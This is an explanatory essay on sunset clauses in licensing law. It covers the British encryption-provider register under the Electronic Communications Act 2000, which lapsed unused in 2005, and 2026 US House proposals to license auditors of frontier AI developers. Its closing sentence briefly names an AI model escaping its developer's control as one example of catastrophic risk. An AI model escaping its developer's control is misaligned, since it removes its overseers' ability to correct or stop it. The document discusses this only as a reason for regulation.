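# Sunset clauses for AI licensing powers and the British encryption register that lapsed in 2005

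## What a sunset clause is and the forms it takes

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, or a power under a law, on a set date unless someone takes a stated step to keep it in force. Most statutes have no such date and stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Legislators add sunset clauses when they doubt that a law should last, as with emergency powers, measures passed in a hurry, and rules for technologies that may change greatly within a few years. English parliaments were using sunset clauses by 1500, as Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) note in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*. The House of Commons has had a rule since 1811 that a temporary law must state its exact duration in a separate clause.

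The name comes from the United States in the 1970s. The political scientist Theodore Lowi had proposed a "tenure of statutes" act, and by his own account the campaign group Common Cause took up the idea and renamed it sunset legislation. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version of it by 1982, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). Under these laws, state agencies, including licensing boards, closed on a schedule unless the legislature voted to keep them.

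Expiry dates are complicated in licensing, especially when people disagree about how dangerous the licensed technology is. Britain had such a disagreement over encryption. In 2000 Parliament gave ministers five years to start a register of encryption providers, and in 2005 the power lapsed unused. Legislators now have a similar disagreement over frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. When a regulator can decide who may build or sell a disputed technology, the effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. People use "sunset" for at least five different arrangements, some of which loosen control when the date arrives and some of which tighten it.

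### What a licence consists of

A licence, a register and an official mark of quality differ in what happens to a person who goes without one. The economist Milton Friedman drew these distinctions in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) while arguing against nearly all licensing, and they are useful whether or not one accepts his argument.

Under registration, people who carry on an activity must put their names on an official list, but the state cannot turn away anyone willing to sign. Friedman's example is a list of shops that sell firearms, which might help the police find out who had access to guns. Under certification, a public body vouches for someone's skill but cannot stop uncertified people from doing the same work. In most American states in 1962, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under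 licensing, the strictest of the three, people without a licence may not do the work at all and risk a fine or jail if they do.

"Voluntary approval" is a plainer name for certification, an official mark of quality that a provider may seek but can lawfully do without. A scheme's official label doesn't reliably show whether it is voluntary. The "register of approved providers" in the UK Parliament's *Electronic Communications Act 2000* was voluntary approval, since nothing in the scheme barred unapproved firms from trading. A scheme can also change category over time. Friedman observed that states tended to reserve more and more tasks for certified accountants, and for those tasks the certificate had become a licence.

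A licence is permission to do what the law otherwise forbids. A licensing law therefore has two parts, a prohibition that applies to everybody and a power to exempt particular people from it. A drafter can attach an expiry date to either part or to both. Suppose a law forbids anyone to train a very large AI model without a licence. If the whole scheme expires on 1 January, anyone may train one from 2 January. If only the regulator's power to grant licences expires, the prohibition survives and nobody can get a new licence. The expiry date may look like deregulation, but it creates a ban for everyone except existing holders, who can continue until their own licences run out. If only the prohibition expires, the regulator can still issue licences but nobody needs one, so the scheme becomes a form of voluntary approval.

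Some drafters deal with existing permissions and future ones separately. The New South Wales *Terrorism (Police Powers) Act 2002* does this for preventative detention orders, which restrain people rather than permit something but raise the same drafting problem. In AustLII's text of the Act, one subsection ends every order still in force at the end of 16 December 2026, and another stops anyone from applying for or making an order after that date. Guidance for British drafters on the UK Parliament website warns of a related problem, which is that rules a minister has made under a temporary Act fall when the Act expires. General law softens the effect, but the drafter may still need a specific savings provision, which preserves existing rights, duties or penalties after a law ends.

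### How an Act gets from the statute book into force

In Britain, a bill becomes an Act of Parliament when the monarch assents to it, but the Act need not have any legal effect from that day. Bringing it into force is a separate step called commencement. Some Acts specify the date. Many leave it to a minister, for which the drafting guidance recommends the wording "on such day as X may by regulations appoint". The word "may" permits the minister to choose a day, and the wording by itself sets no limit on how long the minister can wait.

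Ministers never bring some provisions into force. Lord Norton, a constitutional scholar who wrote the foreword to the study by Molloy and colleagues, calls such provisions "law but not law". His best example is the Easter Act 1928, a whole statute fixing the date of Easter, which no minister has ever brought into force. A government may also delay deliberately, keeping a power in reserve in case an industry's attempt to regulate itself fails.

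The minister's order is secondary legislation, which is law that a minister makes under a power in an Act, without a new bill. Orders and regulations are both secondary legislation, and most are made as documents called statutory instruments. Parliament's control over these instruments varies. Under the negative procedure, an instrument stands unless either House votes to annul it, so inaction amounts to agreement. Affirmative resolution requires both Houses to vote in favour.

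*Coronavirus Act renewal* (Fowler, 2021) describes two versions of the affirmative procedure, and the difference matters for renewals. In the "draft affirmative" version, the minister cannot sign the instrument until Parliament has approved it. In the "made affirmative" version, the minister signs first and Parliament votes afterwards, when the law may already have changed.

### Five devices under one name

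The UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* defines the term as a provision that gives a bill an expiry date once it becomes law, so that Parliament can decide on its merits again after a fixed period. This describes an **expiry clause**, which ends a power already in operation unless someone renews it. Renewal means extending the power past that date, by statute or by order. A power lapses if nobody renews it.

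An expiry clause can cover one section of one Act or, as in Australia, an entire class of law. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2025), many Australian legislative instruments end automatically on a 1 April or 1 October ten years after registration, and a department that wants to keep one must make and register a replacement before then. Writing a replacement is more work than extending the old text by a vote, and it gives the department a reason to reread the instrument.

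A **commencement deadline** repeals a power if no one has brought it into force by a set date. The clause that ended the British encryption register was of this type. Commencement deadlines are easy to confuse with what the legal scholar Ranchordás and others call sunrise clauses, which only delay a law's start. When a commencement deadline arrives, people have no results from the power's use to argue about, unlike at an expiry date, when the regulator has used the power for some years.

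Canada has made the commencement deadline a general rule. Its *Statutes Repeal Act* (2008), in force since June 2010, covers federal Acts and parts of Acts whose starting date Parliament left the government to choose. Within the first five sitting days of each year, the Minister of Justice must give each House a list of every such provision that received assent at least nine years before the previous 31 December and had not come into force by that date. The Act repeals each listed provision at the end of that year unless the government has brought it into force by then or either House has resolved to exempt it.

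The Canadian period is usually given as ten years, which is roughly right, but it can be nearly eleven depending on the date of assent. A provision that received assent on 31 December 2016 goes on the early 2026 list and, if nobody intervenes, lapses on 31 December 2026, exactly ten years after assent. One that received assent on 1 January 2016 just misses the 2025 list, so it lapses on that same day in 2026, nearly eleven years after assent.

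The exception for resolutions is wide. It was the most significant change to the bill after its first introduction in 2002, according to a speech reproduced by openparliament.ca (2006). A resolution from either House is enough for a deferral, which lasts a year, as a member of the Senate of Canada explained when the motion came up again in December 2025. The Senate agreed to that motion on 9 December, about three weeks before the deadline. Government departments prepare the list of items to save, and the Cabinet ratifies it. Until 2023 the Senate usually just adopted the matching motion. The inquiry of November 2025 was only the third time any parliamentary committee had examined the list.

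That inquiry covered 28 Acts or provisions. In its *Second Report* (2025), the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs accepted that the government could not control some of the delays, because commencement had to wait for a treaty, other legislation, or decisions by provinces, territories or First Nations. The committee also asked the government to include reasons and a timetable with each year's list, which suggests that senators had been voting without them.

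Many of the 18 Acts listed, in whole or in part, in the Department of Justice Canada's *2026 Annual Report Statutes Repeal Act* are old. The entire Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act of 1998 is still not in force after 28 years and must have been deferred repeatedly. So the Canadian deadline mostly serves to require an annual explanation. The department's summary page on the Statutes Repeal Act describes a similarly modest purpose, to ensure that someone considers bringing these laws into force. The British deadline of 2005 was stricter because ministers could not defer it.

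People most often mistake the **review clause** for a sunset clause. It requires a law to be examined by a set date, but the law stays in force whatever the examination finds. A University of Birmingham page, *Sunset Clauses* (2018), counts provisions that trigger a review as a form of sunset clause. The British government separates the two in its explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, where a sunset provision makes legislation cease to have effect at a particular time and a review provision requires a person to assess the legislation's effectiveness within a period or at the end of it. The government's distinction is better for comparing powers, since the comparison is about whether a power survives.

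The confusion is understandable because legislators often use sunset and review clauses together. The American state laws of the 1970s did so by design. The summary in Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982) describes periodic review of agencies "under the threat of automatic termination", and McMurtry likewise treats the threat and the review as the two basic components of a sunset law. Without the threat, such a law would contain only a review clause.

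The **fixed term of an individual licence** is different because its expiry ends one holder's permission and leaves the law unchanged. The holder must apply again to continue, and if the holder forgets or the regulator declines to act, the general prohibition applies to that holder like everyone else. An AI developer whose two-year licence lapses must therefore stop, whereas if a regulator's two-year licensing power lapses along with the prohibition, every developer can operate without a licence.

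The last form is the **expiry of a bar on regulating**, in which the temporary law restrains the regulators. The usual American version is time-limited preemption, in which federal law overrides state law for a set period. An Act of Congress might, for example, forbid the states to regulate some activity for five years, after which they would get their powers back unless Congress extended the bar. Members of Congress have proposed time limits of this sort for AI.

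British law can produce a similar result through the wording of a temporary Act. If the Act repeals an older law and then *expires*, the older law revives, according to the drafting guidance. If Parliament instead provides that the temporary Act is "repealed" on the closing date, the older law stays repealed. A government that suspends rules as an experiment could therefore end up with either outcome, depending on which word is used.

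| Device | Who must act | By what procedure | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | Ministers or legislators who want to keep the power | A new Act, or an order where the Act allows one | The power lapses | People whom the power restricts |
| Commencement deadline | The minister who holds the unused power | A commencement order, sometimes with the approval of both Houses | The power ends without ever having operated | People whom the power would have restricted |
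| Review clause | The reviewer whom the law names | An assessment, usually with a report | The reviewer is in breach of a duty and the power continues | Supporters of the power |
| Fixed term of a licence | The licence holder, then the regulator | An application and a fresh grant | The permission ends and the prohibition stays | Supporters of restriction, and the holder's competitors |
| Expiry of a bar on regulating | Legislators who want the bar to last | A new Act | The bar ends and regulators may act again | Supporters of regulation |

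A legislator who wants strict control of a technology should therefore like short licence terms and short-lived preemption, and dislike expiry clauses and commencement deadlines. Someone who supports "sunsets in AI law" could want either stricter or looser control, depending on which kind of sunset they mean.

The right-hand column is a simplification, because the "people whom the power restricts" are not always the firms that already hold licences. Friedman argued that the pressure to license an occupation invariably comes from its own members, who gain when the law keeps newcomers out. He cited a finding that three-quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. If he was even partly right, the established firms in a licensed industry may lobby for renewal, while a lapse would benefit competitors who do not exist yet and so cannot lobby.

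### A hard case: renewal by ministerial order

The definitions are harder to apply when ministers can renew a power without a new Act, because the clause could then be seen as either an expiry clause or a review clause with added formalities.

Britain's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 lets the Home Secretary restrict the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects whom no court has convicted. The powers expire on a set date, but a minister can continue them by order once both Houses of Parliament have approved a draft. Ministers did this in 2016, and the Home Office's *Continuation Order 2021* extended the powers again, to the end of 13 December 2026. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27*, published in October 2026, includes a further draft continuation order.

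The four questions in the table show fairly clearly that this is an expiry clause. The powers lapse unless a minister makes an order and both Houses approve it, and the people under restriction gain if they lapse. Renewal by order is easier than renewal by Act, because Parliament votes once on a short text that it cannot amend. One may well think that too easy, but the ease of renewal is a separate matter from what happens if nobody acts.

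The Coronavirus Act 2020 is harder to classify because it had two mechanisms that people often confused. The first was an expiry clause, under which the Act's temporary provisions would end after two years. It was a soft one, because ministers could extend the deadline by up to six months at a time using the made affirmative procedure, so Parliament would vote only after the extension was already law. The second was a House of Commons vote every six months on whether the temporary provisions should continue. Fowler calls this a "quasi-sunset", which is apt because a vote against continuing would only have obliged ministers to make regulations ending the provisions (apart from those in devolved areas) within 21 days. The six-monthly vote was closer to a review clause with an unusually strong sanction.

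An expiry clause can be weaker still. MPs once debated a proposal, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 1*, for an Act that would expire after five years unless a minister made an order in the fifth year to continue it. If such an order had needed no vote, the clause would still have met the definition, because the power would have lapsed without an order. But it would have lapsed only if the minister who held it failed to act, and ministers rarely forget to renew a power they are using.

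## The British encryption register and how it lapsed in 2005

British ministers never used their power to register encryption providers, so nobody had to decide whether to renew it. Parliament passed the power in May 2000, after most of the controversial parts of the original plan had been dropped. That plan, published by an earlier government in 1997, would have made it a crime to provide encryption services to the public without a licence. Under the 2000 Act, registration was a voluntary mark of quality, and ministers had five years to introduce it.

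### From compulsory licences to voluntary approval

Encryption turns data into a code that only someone with the right key can read. Banks had long used it, and in the 1990s other businesses wanted it for trade over the internet. It could keep messages secret and support electronic signatures, which show who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Police and intelligence agencies worried that criminals would want it too, since a warrant to intercept messages is of little use if investigators cannot read them.

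John Major's Conservative government hoped to satisfy both sides through "trusted third parties", organisations that would manage customers' keys and vouch for their identities. Ian Taylor, a minister at the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), published the plan on 19 March 1997, according to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament. The DTI's *Licensing of Trusted Third Parties for the Provision of Encryption Services* (1997) proposed that any organisation offering encryption services to the British public would first need a licence, including providers of free services and foreign firms that reached British customers over the internet. Closed systems would have been exempt. A bank could have encrypted its customers' home banking without a licence, but it would have needed one if it let those customers use the system to write to each other.

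The department had considered two milder arrangements. Under "negative licensing", anyone could have provided services until they broke conditions fixed in advance. Under accreditation, a provider could have chosen to seek official recognition. The department rejected both because it thought incompetent firms would enter a young market and damage customers' trust. Parliament enacted something close to accreditation three years later.

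The licence was also meant to help the police. Licensed providers would have stored their customers' encryption keys, an arrangement called key escrow, and handed over a key when a Secretary of State issued a warrant for it. The department expected providers to hand over keys within an hour. It did not want keys that people used only for signatures.

The DTI described the use of licensed third parties as voluntary, which was true for customers. They could have chosen a licensed provider, registered with a foreign one or made their own arrangements, whereas providers would have had no choice about licensing. The customers' freedom also weakened the plan, because a careful criminal could avoid licensed providers. The department acknowledged that criminals might register abroad to escape British rules, and that it might need further legislation to reach keys held elsewhere.

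Labour won the general election of May 1997 and inherited the consultation. The DTI's *Summary of Responses* counts 260 replies. It reports that 45% agreed and 45% disagreed that providers should be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) when a customer's key leaked.

The new government retreated in two steps. On 27 April 1998 the junior minister Barbara Roche announced that licensing would be voluntary (Hansard, 1998). The DTI's *Secure Electronic Commerce Statement* gave the details the same day and kept much of the old policy. A firm that took a licence for encryption services would still have had to store keys in a way that made recovery possible. The department also planned to give the police a separate power to demand keys, with proper authority, from anyone who held them.

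That separate power weakened the case for licensing. The 1997 scheme had combined consumer protection with police access to keys, and if the police could go directly to whoever held a key, they had less need of a licensed company. Industry was also arguing that compulsory key storage, known as escrow, would hold back electronic commerce. On 5 March 1999 the Trade and Industry Secretary, Stephen Byers, said that the government would consult on a scheme that did not require licence holders to provide escrow (Hansard, 1999). A task force of officials and representatives of BT and IBM reported that May, and the government then confirmed that approval would carry no escrow requirement. The government had dropped compulsory licensing by April 1998, about a year before it dropped compulsory escrow.

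In July 1999 the government published a draft Bill in the DTI's *Promoting Electronic Commerce* (1999). The department had stopped calling the permission a licence. It thought "approvals regime" was a better name because nobody would have to apply and it had dropped a plan to give signatures from licensed providers a special status in court. The House of Commons Trade and Industry Committee had questioned whether the country still needed an electronic commerce bill once escrow was gone, but thought it prudent for ministers to take powers for a statutory scheme and hold them in reserve.

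The July draft had no sunset clause. Ministers could have started the scheme at any time without a vote. The draft also contained the police powers to demand keys and had no clause forbidding key escrow.

Most of this had changed by the end of November, when MPs held their first full debate on the Bill's principles, at second reading. According to Hansard, Patricia Hewitt, the minister in charge, said that the police powers would move to a Home Office bill, that a new clause prohibited key escrow requirements, and that the approval powers would lapse if the industry regulated itself well. She wanted the approval powers in reserve in case a self-regulatory scheme, soon known as tScheme, failed.

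The Conservative MP Nick Gibb pointed out that the Bill as drafted still let ministers start the register without a vote in either House. Hewitt promised to come to the House if they did, and when Gibb replied that he meant a vote, she suggested that he raise it in committee. The Act as passed requires a vote in both Houses. The Conservatives supported the Bill at third reading on 25 January 2000, although their spokesman Alan Duncan said they would have preferred it without Part I (Hansard, 2000).

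### What Part I would have set up

The Bill became the Electronic Communications Act 2000 on 25 May 2000. Part I of the Act, on "cryptography service providers", had six sections when the UK Parliament passed it.

Section 1 required the Secretary of State to keep a register of approved providers. Each entry would have given the provider's name and address, the approved services, and the conditions of approval. The minister also had to open the register to public inspection and publicise any approval he withdrew or changed.

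Section 2 dealt with the approvals themselves. A provider could apply for some of its services and leave out others, so a firm might have had approval for certifying signatures while selling its secret-messaging service without any. Before granting approval, the minister had to be satisfied of four things:

- the applicant would meet technical and other requirements that regulations laid down for the service;
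- the applicant met any requirements that regulations laid down for the provider itself;
- the applicant was able and willing to keep to the conditions of the approval;
- the applicant was "otherwise a fit and proper person".

The Act does not define "fit and proper", so the fourth test would have left the minister much discretion. The minister could also set conditions on matters unconnected with the approved service, and some conditions could still bind a provider after it lost its approval. The minister could demand information, but only if it seemed relevant to the four tests, and could go to court to get it. A provider that disliked the terms could refuse the approval and carry on trading.

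Some providers might well have done so. At third reading, the Liberal Democrat MP Brian Cotter recalled that ministers had given a rough cost of £30,000 or £50,000 for a medium-sized company, in return for a mark of quality that carried no special legal privileges.

Section 3 allowed the minister to appoint anyone, public or private, to run the scheme, but only the minister could make regulations. In March 1999 Byers expected the telecommunications regulator, Oftel, to do the job. By July the DTI preferred to leave open how a public body and the industry would divide the work, because the market was changing too fast.

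Section 4 protected what providers told the regulator. Anyone who disclosed such information about a particular business or a person's private affairs without consent could go to prison for up to two years, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and running the scheme. This was the only criminal offence in Part I. The 1997 plan, by contrast, would mainly have criminalised providing services without a licence.

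Section 5 covered regulations, which would have supplied most of the technical detail. The minister had to consult the people affected by the approval requirements. The first set of regulations needed an affirmative resolution, and later sets would stand unless either House annulled them. In practice, a minister who wanted a working register would therefore have needed to win two rounds of votes, one to bring Part I into force and another on the first regulations.

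Section 6 defined the services that could receive approval as those that helped senders, recipients or storers of electronic data use cryptography, either to keep the data secret or to establish that it was authentic and unaltered. The DTI's notes on the draft gave examples such as issuing certificates for signatures, time-stamping documents and storing keys. The section excluded the sale of software or hardware unless the sale was integral to a wider service, so a shop that only sold boxed encryption software could not have registered.

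The six sections did not prohibit anyone from providing encryption. DTI had explained in its notes that providers could operate without registering, and Hewitt told MPs that this would still be true if ministers ever set up the scheme. A government would have needed another Act to make approval compulsory.

### The bar on key escrow

Some people still feared that escrow would return as a condition of approval. Ministers could have required approved providers to store customers' keys, as the DTI had planned in 1998, while keeping the scheme formally voluntary.

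Under section 14, nothing in the Act allowed a minister, or anyone running the approvals scheme, to require a person to deposit a key with someone else. The drafters defined a key broadly enough to include passwords and algorithms, and treated any act that made a key available to another person as a deposit. Hewitt told MPs that the ban would cover a requirement to use storage technology that let someone else recreate the key.

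Two exceptions applied only to section 8, a separate power outside Part I to update the many old laws that required paper documents. Under the first, an order could require anyone who sent encrypted information to give the intended recipient the key. Hewitt's example was an abattoir owner who files returns with the Ministry of Agriculture, which has to be able to read them. The second covered records that the law requires people to keep, such as safety records from nuclear power stations. An order could not make the keeper deposit the key with a third party, but it could require some other precaution against losing it, such as keeping a readable copy in a safe.

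Duncan had worried that these exceptions might be "key escrow through the back door", but he withdrew his amendment after Hewitt's explanation. However, section 14 restricted only the powers in the Electronic Communications Act. It could not stop Parliament from giving the police a power over keys in a different Act, and Parliament did so two months later.

### How the five-year clause worked

Section 1 contained a duty to keep the register, but the duty did not apply until a minister brought Part I into force. Three subsections of section 16 set the rules for doing so.

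Subsection (2) allowed the Secretary of State to choose the starting day by order, with different days for different purposes. Subsection (3) required both Houses to approve a draft of any order bringing any of Part I into force before he made it, which is known as the "draft affirmative" procedure. Subsection (4), the sunset clause, repealed Part I if he had made no order bringing it into force by the end of five years.

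The five years included the day the Act passed, so they ran from 25 May 2000 to the end of 24 May 2005. The repeal then took effect automatically, without any need for a minister to sign anything or explain the decision, or for either House to vote. To keep the power, ministers had to start the register in time or go back to Parliament for a new Act.

If ministers had made an order within the five years, subsection (4) could no longer have repealed Part I. The register would then have continued until Parliament abolished it, because no other provision of the Act gave it an end date. The five-year limit applied only to how long ministers could wait before making the order. Anyone who wanted Parliament to reconsider the scheme after some years of operation would have needed an additional expiry clause.

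Ministers had to make an order by the deadline, but on a literal reading the order did not have to take effect by then. A minister could perhaps have made an order in May 2005 that started the register in 2006. The effect of a partial order is also unclear. Subsection (3) refers to "any of Part I" and subsection (4) to "Part I", so if a minister had started only the definitions in section 6, lawyers could have argued over whether the other five sections survived.

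No minister tested any of this. On 6 July 2000 Hewitt signed the *Electronic Communications Act 2000 (Commencement No. 1) Order 2000*, which brought three other sections into force on 25 July, including the one that made electronic signatures admissible as evidence. She made the order under the same subsection (2), but it did not bring Part I into force, as its explanatory note states. It is the only commencement order listed in the annotations to section 16 of the Act.

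### 25 May 2005

The current text of the UK Act shows a row of dots in place of Part I, with a note that section 16(4) repealed it on 25 May 2005. Some online accounts wrongly give May 2006. No register ever operated under Part I, so there were no approved providers for a savings provision to protect. The rest of the Act, including the rules on electronic signatures, stayed in force.

The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British group that had campaigned against encryption controls since 1998, timed its press release for one minute past midnight. It began, "The 'crypto wars' are finally over - and we've won!", referring to the disputes over state control of encryption that had started in the United States in the 1970s. In FIPR's *The Crypto Wars Are Over!* (2005), its chair, Ross Anderson, said time had proved the campaigners right that there was no real conflict between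 privacy and security. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP and had faced a US criminal investigation over its export, was pleased to see the "last remnant" of the British dispute go.

The campaigners had won most of what they wanted several years earlier. By 2005 Part I allowed neither compulsory licences nor key escrow, and the repeal removed only the option of an official quality mark. FIPR itself called the power "vestigial", which seems fair.

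The group's explanation of why the power existed is more doubtful. The group says the intelligence agencies remained nervous after Tony Blair gave up on controls, and the Home Office left the power in the Act. But the DTI was responsible for the Bill, and its minister defended Part I as a fallback for consumers and business. The Commons committee that recommended a reserve power also firmly opposed escrow. The agencies may have pressed for Part I in private, but the public record supports the minister's explanation.

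### The powers that remained

Encryption was still regulated after Part I ended. On the day of the repeal, Gavin McGinty, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, welcomed it but pointed out in Out-Law News' *Government lets go of encryption regulation powers* (2005) that people might still need a licence to send encryption software abroad. This was a licence in the strict sense. The Export Control Act 2002 had recently extended ministers' export licensing powers from physical goods to intangible things such as software.

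In December 1999, while the British Bill was in Parliament, the EU adopted its Electronic Signatures Directive. The Directive prohibited member states from requiring prior authorisation for certification services, which support electronic signatures. States could still run voluntary accreditation schemes, and they had to supervise providers that issued "qualified certificates", which link a signature to a person and meet standards in the Directive.

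Britain implemented the supervisory part through the Electronic Signatures Regulations 2002, in force from 8 March that year. The Secretary of State had to keep these signature providers under review and maintain a register of them if they were established in the UK and served the public. This duty began three years before Part I lapsed, but the register was of a different kind, since a provider did not need the minister's approval before it began work.

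The Directive also limited how a later government could have used Part I. It allowed a voluntary register but banned prior authorisation, such as a compulsory licence, for signature services. The 1997 plan would have broken this ban because it covered firms that only certified public keys. The Directive gave governments more freedom to regulate services that kept messages secret, where public policy or public security was at stake. The ban therefore covered only about half of what section 6 defined, though that half mattered most to the law on signatures.

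The police got their powers from a separate statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which received royal assent that July. Part III contains the key-disclosure powers that the government took out of the draft Bill in 1999. Under it, the authorities can serve a notice requiring a person to decrypt information and, in some circumstances, to surrender the key. Because notices are served case by case, nobody has to deposit keys in advance.

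McGinty thought that these powers had given ministers the confidence to let Part I lapse. This is a persuasive account of the policy since 1997 as a whole, because access to keys had been one of the two reasons for licensing. It explains less about the lapse in 2005, because section 14 had already prevented Part I from giving the police any keys. The register's only remaining purpose was to help customers identify competent providers, which the disclosure powers did not do. Ministers were relying on the industry's own scheme for that.

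As McGinty noted, Part III of the investigatory powers Act was itself not yet in force in May 2005. Parliament had let ministers choose when to start it and had set no deadline. They brought it into force on 1 October 2007, more than seven years after royal assent. If Part III had contained a five-year clause like the one in section 16, it would have lapsed in July 2005.

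## Licensing frontier AI models and the proposals that carry an expiry date

The British plan of 1997 would have licensed companies that offered encryption. Legislators who want to license frontier AI have more options. They could require permission to run an AI company, train a particular model, release it, or audit the company that built it. The main American proposals of 2026 would license only the auditors. A draft from June would have ended most of its rules for frontier AI after three years, but the shorter version that reached the House in July has no expiry dates.

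### What a government could license

Under a developer licensing scheme, only licence holders could build frontier models. Much like a banking regulator, the licensing body would examine a company's finances, security and staff, then mostly let it choose its own projects. Newcomers would find this hardest, since they would need permission before they had a product to show. The scheme's problem for the regulator is that it might approve a company years before that company built anything dangerous.

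If each very large training run needed a licence, even an approved company would need permission before starting one. The regulator would be deciding before the model existed, so it would have to rely on the company's plans and on tests of earlier models. It would also need a rule for which runs require a licence. American bills generally use the amount of computation, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

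Under a release licence, a company could train any model it liked but could not offer it to others until the regulator agreed. Most countries license medicines this way. A large advantage is that the regulator can test the finished product, but the developer may already be using the model inside the company, where some of the worst risks arise. Expiry is also awkward for published models. When the licence ends, a company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot recall the copies other people have.

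Licensing auditors stops unlicensed people from doing official audits but leaves developers free to train and release models. It affects developers only if another rule requires them to hire a licensed auditor, and even then the auditor's disapproval does not necessarily prevent training or release.

### The June draft and its three-year dates

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the discussion draft known in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered many subjects, including jobs and education, but four of its sections are relevant here.

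Section 102 would have set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by statute, within the Department of Commerce, to evaluate models, write voluntary standards and license auditors. Section 111 would have required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers would also have had to report on each new frontier model when they released it, and to tell the Center about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Section 112 would have required every frontier model developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. Section 121, the preemption clause, would have stopped the states from regulating the development of AI models.

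All four sections would have expired three years after enactment. The sections on transparency, audits and preemption included the words "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it prior to that date". The section on the Center did not, but this makes little difference, since Congress can always extend a law by passing another one. The Commerce Secretary's power to write transparency regulations would have ended on the same day, except for making minor corrections. The draft's whistleblower protections had no expiry date.

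Renewal would therefore have needed a new Act of Congress. No American official could have extended these sections by order, whereas British ministers can extend their powers over terrorism suspects that way. The three years started at enactment, but developers had up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so those duties might have operated for only about two years.

The shared date gave people on both sides a reason to negotiate. When the sections lapsed, developers would have escaped the federal duties, but the states would have regained the power to regulate model development. A company that disliked the audits might still have wanted Congress to renew the package to avoid fifty different sets of rules. But Congress could have renewed preemption alone, and then neither the federal transparency and audit duties nor any state law specifically about model development would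 have applied.

The preemption clause covered the development of a model but not what happened on or after its deployment. A state could not have required a licence for a training run during the three years, but it could perhaps have required one for releasing a product built on the model.

Reaction to the draft focused on other matters. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

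### The FRONTIER Act drops the dates

Obernolte introduced a new bill on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. The bill is H.R. 9925, and its five original cosponsors include Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

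The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has none of the earlier three-year expiry dates. None of its nine sections expires, and the Act as a whole has no end date. The duties on developers and the limits on the states would continue if Congress did nothing.

Those limits are narrower than those in the June draft. States could not impose new requirements that AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, have outsiders audit them or report safety incidents. They could still protect children and consumers, and regulate how other businesses use AI. But the audit wording also covers any rule that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with building or releasing a model, if the rule concerns catastrophic risk. This would probably prevent a state from licensing frontier models on safety grounds, and only a new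 Act of Congress could restore that power. A state legislator who hoped to license models one day should therefore have preferred the June draft, even though its preemption was broader.

The July bill relies on review clauses instead. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would review the rules on risk frameworks at least once a year and the size thresholds at least every two years. Congress's audit office would report annually on the market for verification organisations. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but may not lower it, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress changes it.

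The duty to hire a verification organisation begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. The Under Secretary must write the licensing regulations within 180 days of enactment, but the bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence. If suitable applicants never appeared, or officials were slow, the duty might never begin. It would still remain law indefinitely, whereas the unused power to start the British encryption register lapsed in 2005.

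### How far this is from licensing models

Both texts license auditors, and neither would require a developer to obtain the government's approval before training or releasing a model.

The FRONTIER Act would require only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and would recommend corrections. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do, and could keep releasing models in the meantime. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verification organisation or answer its report. The bill has no specific penalty for rejecting the organisation's advice, although the Under Secretary's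 regulations might make some corrections compulsory.

The auditor's own licence is a real licence, because an organisation could not do this work without one. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing risk. Under the June draft, the Center was expected to relicense auditors periodically. The July bill sets no fixed term, but the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, among other things, advances in technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. This seems a sensible substitute for an expiry date, since nobody knows how quickly the methods will become outdated, but it depends on an official noticing that they have.

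Two other parts of the bill come closer to licensing developers.

One is an annual disclosure statement. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement and payment of a fee. In Friedman's terms this is registration, although it resembles a one-year licence. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete one. The specific penalty is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company of this size could easily afford. It is unclear whether the general penalty of up to $1 million a day would also apply. A later Congress could turn the scheme into licensing fairly easily by adding a power to refuse, because the prohibition and the yearly term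 are already there.

The other is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means a risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It might do so, for instance, by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

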